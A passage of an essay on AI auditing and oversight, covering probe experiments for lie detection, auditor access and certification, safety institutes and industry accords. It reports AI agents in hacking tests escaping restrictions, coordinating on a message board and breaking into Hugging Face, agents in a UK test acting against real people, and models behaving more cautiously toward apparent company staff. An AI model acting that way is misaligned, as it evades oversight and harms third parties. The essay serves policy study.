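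The fairness task was to estimate how far a classifier's average prediction differs between two groups, or |E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 0]|, where *f* is the classifier, *a* marks the group and E means the average. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them. The result supports O'Neil's view, at least for the kind of audit she does.

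In the substitution task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection 1. Probes with black-box access, meaning only the final prediction, stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power they had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

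When probes judged whether a language model's reply was a lie, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised their AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer scored 0.92. With both 3,000 transcripts and that layer, the score was 0.98. For Mistral, however, deeper layers kept helping, and extra data could make up for missing access.

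These lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. They were trained on examples from models told to deceive. When the researchers tested them on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance, and more training data often made results slightly worse. An auditor will rarely know in advance what sort of lie to look for, or have thousands of replies labelled as lies or honest answers.

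The experiment has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny and took five inputs drawn from artificial data. The researchers' curves show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well the probes work. Most importantly, the probes could only read activations. The experiment did not test the value of training the model further or seeing its training data and documents, so much of Casper's case remains untested. The evidence is too weak to write "one hidden layer" into a law, but it does show that a rule about access alone can require the wrong thing, because a fairness auditor with deep access but only four queries would still do a poor job.

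### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers, two from the non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. They had plenty of data and computing power but could not run the main model.

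For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and addressed seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI said it had shut the main model off from its own researchers too. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

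Within these limits, the team found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The original plan was for two days on site. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later invited them back and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, and METR substantially revised its report. If the work had stopped after two days, it would have relied on a much narrower selection by the company under investigation.

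The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits, mostly to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. Agents running that same model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an AI auditor built on the same model family as the auditee is likely to share its blind spots. They would grade an audit's independence by its weakest result on three questions: who controls the auditor, what technology the two sides share, and whether the auditee could have altered the evidence. By that standard, this investigation was not fully independent, even though the researchers took no fee.

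OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the investigation independent without describing its terms. The company admits serious failings, including that one of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May. It also blames training that rewarded cheating, and says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding. But METR's researchers did not see the company's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

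METR has called for investigators in such cases to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI it eventually got most of the relevant transcripts and spoke with nine researchers. METR admits that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. It stands by its findings, but a right of access would have removed that worry.

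### Who should certify auditors

Companies would find it easier to open their systems to auditors if someone vouched for the auditors. To learn who AI auditors were, Costanza-Chock and colleagues catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Only 56 respondents had worked on an audit. Among auditors, 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee did not make.

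In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, but formal accreditation of auditors was among the least popular of 13 proposals, and 75 people ranked it last. Some feared that accreditation would become a formality or exclude journalists and community groups. The researchers still recommend formally evaluating auditors and considering accreditation, because many auditors also doubted their peers' rigour.

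Research from other fields supports training auditors and agreeing on standards. In one study that Raji and colleagues reviewed, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. When Belgium made its financial auditing standards more rule-based, auditors made fewer errors and became more independent. But very detailed rules can lead auditors to follow a checklist and stop thinking about unusual cases, which are common in AI.

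Licensing, in which the state decides who may practise, has a weaker record. Several studies found that changes to licensing requirements for American accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality, and stricter rules for dentists did not improve average results for patients. Studies of teachers had mixed results. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body, which they expect to restrict the supply of auditors less. But they offer little direct evidence that accreditation improves audits, and it isn't obvious why entry requirements would improve quality more when a professional body sets them instead of a state.

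The evidence is better for checking auditors' work after they enter the field. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. Firms the board could inspect produced better audits than those it could not, and inspections raised quality partly by driving weaker firms out of the market.

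Raji wants a similar board for AI. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes her early version, in which the board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits. The Federal Trade Commission, which already has legal powers to obtain information from companies, would share its access with certified auditors. In the 2022 version, auditors who sold a company's secrets or misused its data could lose their credentials.

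A board of this kind could drive out small auditors along with bad ones, since inspections and paperwork cost a two-person non-profit proportionally more than a large accounting firm. Raji and colleagues want certification to be open to campaign groups, law firms and journalists, but they do not say who would pay for it. The survey also suggests resistance to a single board, as 73% of respondents preferred several regulators, each responsible for its own industry. Requiring certification only for privileged access would reduce the burden on small auditors. Buolamwini and Gebru tested a public product without anyone's approval, and auditors should still be able to do so under a certification scheme.

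Professional standards are still at an early stage. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets competence and impartiality requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work and doesn't show that a particular model is safe or fair.

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government judged the market too immature for accrediting firms or certifying their methods. Certifying a method might imply a consensus that did not exist, and the cost could exclude small firms. In cybersecurity, a comparable process took six months to a year. The government chose to build a profession first, starting with a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need and a study of the information they require. This order seems sensible, although a voluntary code gives nobody the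 power to remove a bad auditor.

### What happens after an audit

Raji's proposal also includes a national system for reporting harm from AI, partly so that auditors know where to look. Such systems work reasonably well elsewhere. Complaints about American nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results, and reports to the US vaccine database have predicted safety problems. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about street conditions, so relying on complaints alone could direct auditors away from the people who most need them. Many people also don't know that an algorithm made a decision about them, so a reporting system would need to be paired with a duty to tell them. That duty was the second most popular proposal in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues.

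Companies' own reports could fill some of the gaps if the law required the right ones. As Goyal and colleagues point out, California's SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

Raji and colleagues want auditors to file their reports in a registry. The public, or at least people vetted by the registry, could read a summary, while regulators might see more. A company could then no longer use a nondisclosure agreement to hide a bad result. O'Neil told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that clients would not hire her if she insisted on publication. A legal requirement would solve that problem because it would bind every auditor. In the survey, 82% of respondents wanted mandatory disclosure, but they split almost evenly between publishing everything and publishing only key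 figures.

The evidence on disclosure is mixed. One study found that food businesses followed safety rules better when inspection results had to be public, while others found similar schemes ineffective. Across ten American jurisdictions, restaurant grades were inflated and inconsistent, and grading took inspectors away from more serious hazards. Limited disclosure may avoid some of these problems. The accounting board keeps certain defects in an audit firm's work private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. A similar rule for AI companies would encourage repairs, but people harmed in the meantime might never learn why.

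Publication also lets others check whether a repair lasted. Facebook had said it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, but repeated outside audits revealed that the discrimination had continued.

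## How audit scholars and government safety institutes differ

Journalists and academics can test a product that anyone can buy, but not a model its maker has not yet released. Several governments have therefore set up safety institutes, whose staff test the most capable general-purpose models of the day, called frontier models, for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Britain founded the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ten other countries have since created similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

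### What the British institute does

No law entitles the AI Safety Institute to see a model. It relies on the goodwill of the leading AI companies, which agreed at a summit in Britain in 2023 to work with governments on testing their next models. In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it could not test everything, so it picked the models most likely to have harmful abilities, based partly on how much computing power was used to train them and how widely available they would be.

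These tests require more access than an ordinary customer has. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks companies for a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and a way to train the model further. A criminal may find a way round the safeguards, so testers need to know what the model could do without them. They also want to talk to the company's engineers and see the company's own test results. The paper does not ask for the model's weights, so it requests less than the full white-box access that Casper and colleagues recommend.

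The institute planned to test in stages. The first stage uses automated questions and tasks and takes a few days. If the results are worrying or surprising, specialists spend a week or two probing the model by hand. Testing in the most serious cases takes several weeks and can include an experiment that compares people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search. Staff write the tests, and even draft the report, before they receive the model, because it may be about to be released.

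In one early project, the institute asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In another, people using basic prompts got past a model's safeguards immediately.

The AI Security Institute reports its findings to the developer, uses them to inform the government and publishes a selection. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests. It never declares a model safe, because it considers the science too immature. It leaves the decision to release a model to the developer. In October 2026, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* repeated that the institute was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

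The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks voluntary cooperation is too weak. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that such cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. The committee wants the government to fill ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to halt their release.

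### Five points of comparison

| | Audits as Raji and other scholars propose them | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check a claim, standard or legal duty and hold the maker to account | Find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| Object | Mostly systems in use, and the organisations behind them | Frontier models, where possible before release |
| Harms covered | Any, but in practice often discrimination, privacy and products that don't work | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of human control |
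| Who may take part | Academics, journalists, campaign groups and audit firms | Government staff and chosen partners |
| What a bad result triggers | Publicity, complaints, and sometimes action by a regulator | Further tests, feedback to the developer and information for the government |

The difference in purpose matters because a model can be dangerous without breaking any promise or law. An auditor needs a standard to check the model against, while the institute can look for dangers without one. But then nobody can say how bad a result must be to require action. The institute has worked on thresholds that would set in advance what level of ability should trigger a response. About two years later, the Commons committee still listed the lack of risk thresholds first among ten gaps.

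A test before release can catch a danger early, but it reveals little about what happens when a hospital or police force uses the model. Raji and Roel Dobbe made a related point about AI safety research in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023). The title refers to a 2016 paper, led by Dario Amodei, that treated safety as preventing accidents caused by poor design. Raji and Dobbe examined real incidents and found that the 2016 paper's vocabulary covered many of them, but they argued that a full explanation of why systems and their safeguards fail must also include the people and organisations around them. Both views fit within Mökander's three layers, since the institute's work resembles his model audit and Raji and Dobbe's concern belongs mostly to governance and application audits.

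The two approaches used to overlap more in the harms they studied. For one of its first demonstrations, the institute asked a language model for career advice for invented teenagers. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time, compared with 13% when the parents were less affluent. Any audit scholar could have run that test. A year later Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" but on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the team had always had these priorities, which is hard to reconcile with the careers test. He assigned bias to other parts of his department, including a programme that funds work on fairness.

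The institute has a good reason to be more secretive than Buolamwini and Gebru were. Publishing a test of photo labelling harms nobody, but publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon may help someone make one. The institute therefore limits information to named staff who need it and uses code names for the companies and tests. As a result, outsiders can't easily check its work, and the people a system is most likely to harm have no part in deciding what to test.

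Secrecy also removes the pressure that seems to have worked on Microsoft and IBM. The institute says that developers can strengthen their safeguards after its feedback. But if a company does nothing about a worrying result, the institute cannot force it to act, and the public may never hear about the result.

### Are public testers more independent?

The companies do not pay the institute, so it avoids the main problem with the auditors in Gujarat. Government testers can also use secret intelligence about who might misuse a model and how. Few people know how to assess frontier models, which is a reason to gather them in one place. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical staff even though it pays less than private firms.

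But a public body can depend on others too. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official's justification was that "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico). The British institute regained access after 17 days. It had not caused the interruption and had no legal means of ending it.

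The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

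The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI), had commissioned a report on the risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. It did not say whether the centre can publish a finding that the White House dislikes.

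The two former officials spoke anonymously, but an earlier report is consistent with their account. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited The Information's report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there, one of them the National Cyber Director. According to Politico's sources, that director's office had also asked for new models to be kept from the British. If both accounts are right, the same office influences both American testing and when an allied government may start its own.

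Public testers also make mistakes and need outside checks. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. The institute deserves credit for reporting the incident, but that September Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to the institute's director that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Raji's proposed oversight board would inspect private auditors, and there is a good case for inspecting public ones in a similar way.

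### Audits of whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, combines parts of both approaches. Like the institutes, it deals with frontier models and dangers such as cyberattacks. Like Raji, Brundage and colleagues want private auditors with access to confidential information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard, and to examine how the company makes decisions as well as its models. They also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally.

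Their scope is wider than the British institute's but narrower than Raji's. It includes misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social problems such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Discrimination has no category of its own, though an auditor might treat it as unintended behaviour.

Because audits can differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell a reader how far to trust the conclusions:

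- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a particular system.
- **Level 2** requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and looks at risks across the company.
- **Level 3** goes further in the same direction, with auditors taking fewer of the company's assurances for granted.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

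They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They concede that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, which means that even a good audit today cannot rule out serious deception by the company. A label that makes this clear could prevent some audit-washing, provided companies can't award it to themselves.

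For that reason, the proposal also includes accreditation with several tiers and an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body based on the American accounting board that Raji also used as a model. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Audit findings would lapse once the company changed the system enough to undermine them. Several of the authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies and would probably gain business from a legal requirement for audits, so they have a financial interest in the plan as well as expertise.

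The British institute could move towards the same arrangement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help define what the government should require of firms that assess AI for critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation body then certify those firms.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's investigators worked at OpenAI only briefly after the Hugging Face break-in. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies continuously. He wanted the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and the evaluators would check that it had. At Anthropic, they would have access similar to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. The company could remove secret, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding because it was unfavourable.

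Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, called this "extremely naive" in Krywko's Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He argues that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless to them as none. But auditors who work alongside staff and join them for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The research on supplier audits supports this worry, since inspectors were more lenient at sites they already knew. However, an embedded evaluator also sees things that a visitor would miss.

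Chiodo and Edwards also distrust the right to redact. Amodei's rule against removing unfavourable findings is less clear than it sounds, because almost anything about an unreleased model is proprietary. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. An outside arbiter could help, as could a rule letting evaluators say publicly when they disagree with a redaction.

Evaluators have proposed conditions of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks AI companies to use several organisations at once and let them publish their disagreements. It also says that the companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends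 continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

These conditions cover financial ties better than careers and friendships. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found gaps in the AI Evaluator Forum's separate set of independence rules. He imagines a man who starts an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. During the evaluation, she offers him a well-paid job. In his reading, the forum's check on employment overlooks pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting. The rules also cannot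 remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access after a harsh report, a pressure METR acknowledged after its work at OpenAI.

Even with access to staff and documents, an evaluator working inside a company might see a model behave more cautiously than it does with the public. In August 2026 researchers at the non-profit Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they appear to be dealing with. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to people presented as AI company employees.

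### The White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. In December they agreed on dates for carrying it out, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

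Of Raji's five design features, these dates only partly settle target and scope. They determine which companies need an auditor, but not which models or dangers the auditor must examine. On independence, the auditors will count as internal oversight by Raji's definition because the companies hire them, however independent their firms are. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

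The dated commitments do not specify what auditors may see or how they will be protected if a company dislikes their findings, though each company could still grant generous terms in its contract. The companies will also write the minimum standards for their own controls. These are due a month after the auditor is hired, so an auditor could begin work before there are any minimum standards to check the company against.

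The steps after the audit are the least certain. The board committee is supposed to meet by the end of January, but the auditor doesn't have to finish by then, so the committee's first review could take place without an audit report. The accord is voluntary, and in November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The companies could make the scrutiny serious by choosing demanding auditors and publishing the auditors' findings, but very little in the timetable requires them to.

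An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 will leave companies less choice by requiring annual audits from 1 January 2028. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But the developer will still commission the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. A compliance audit can also show that a company followed its rules without showing that the rules were good enough.

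*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the American advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, sets out conditions for effective outside assessment. It warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The accord's dates don't guard against the first two failures because they don't settle what the auditor examines. Illinois does better on the third because a company must share at least part of the result.

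A companion piece, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend, and that experts agree on little about which risks matter most. That difficulty remains whoever does the audit. The centre criticises New York City's rule on hiring software, whose scope it thinks was too narrow to change employers' behaviour. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois should be harder to avoid than a test that employers apply to themselves.
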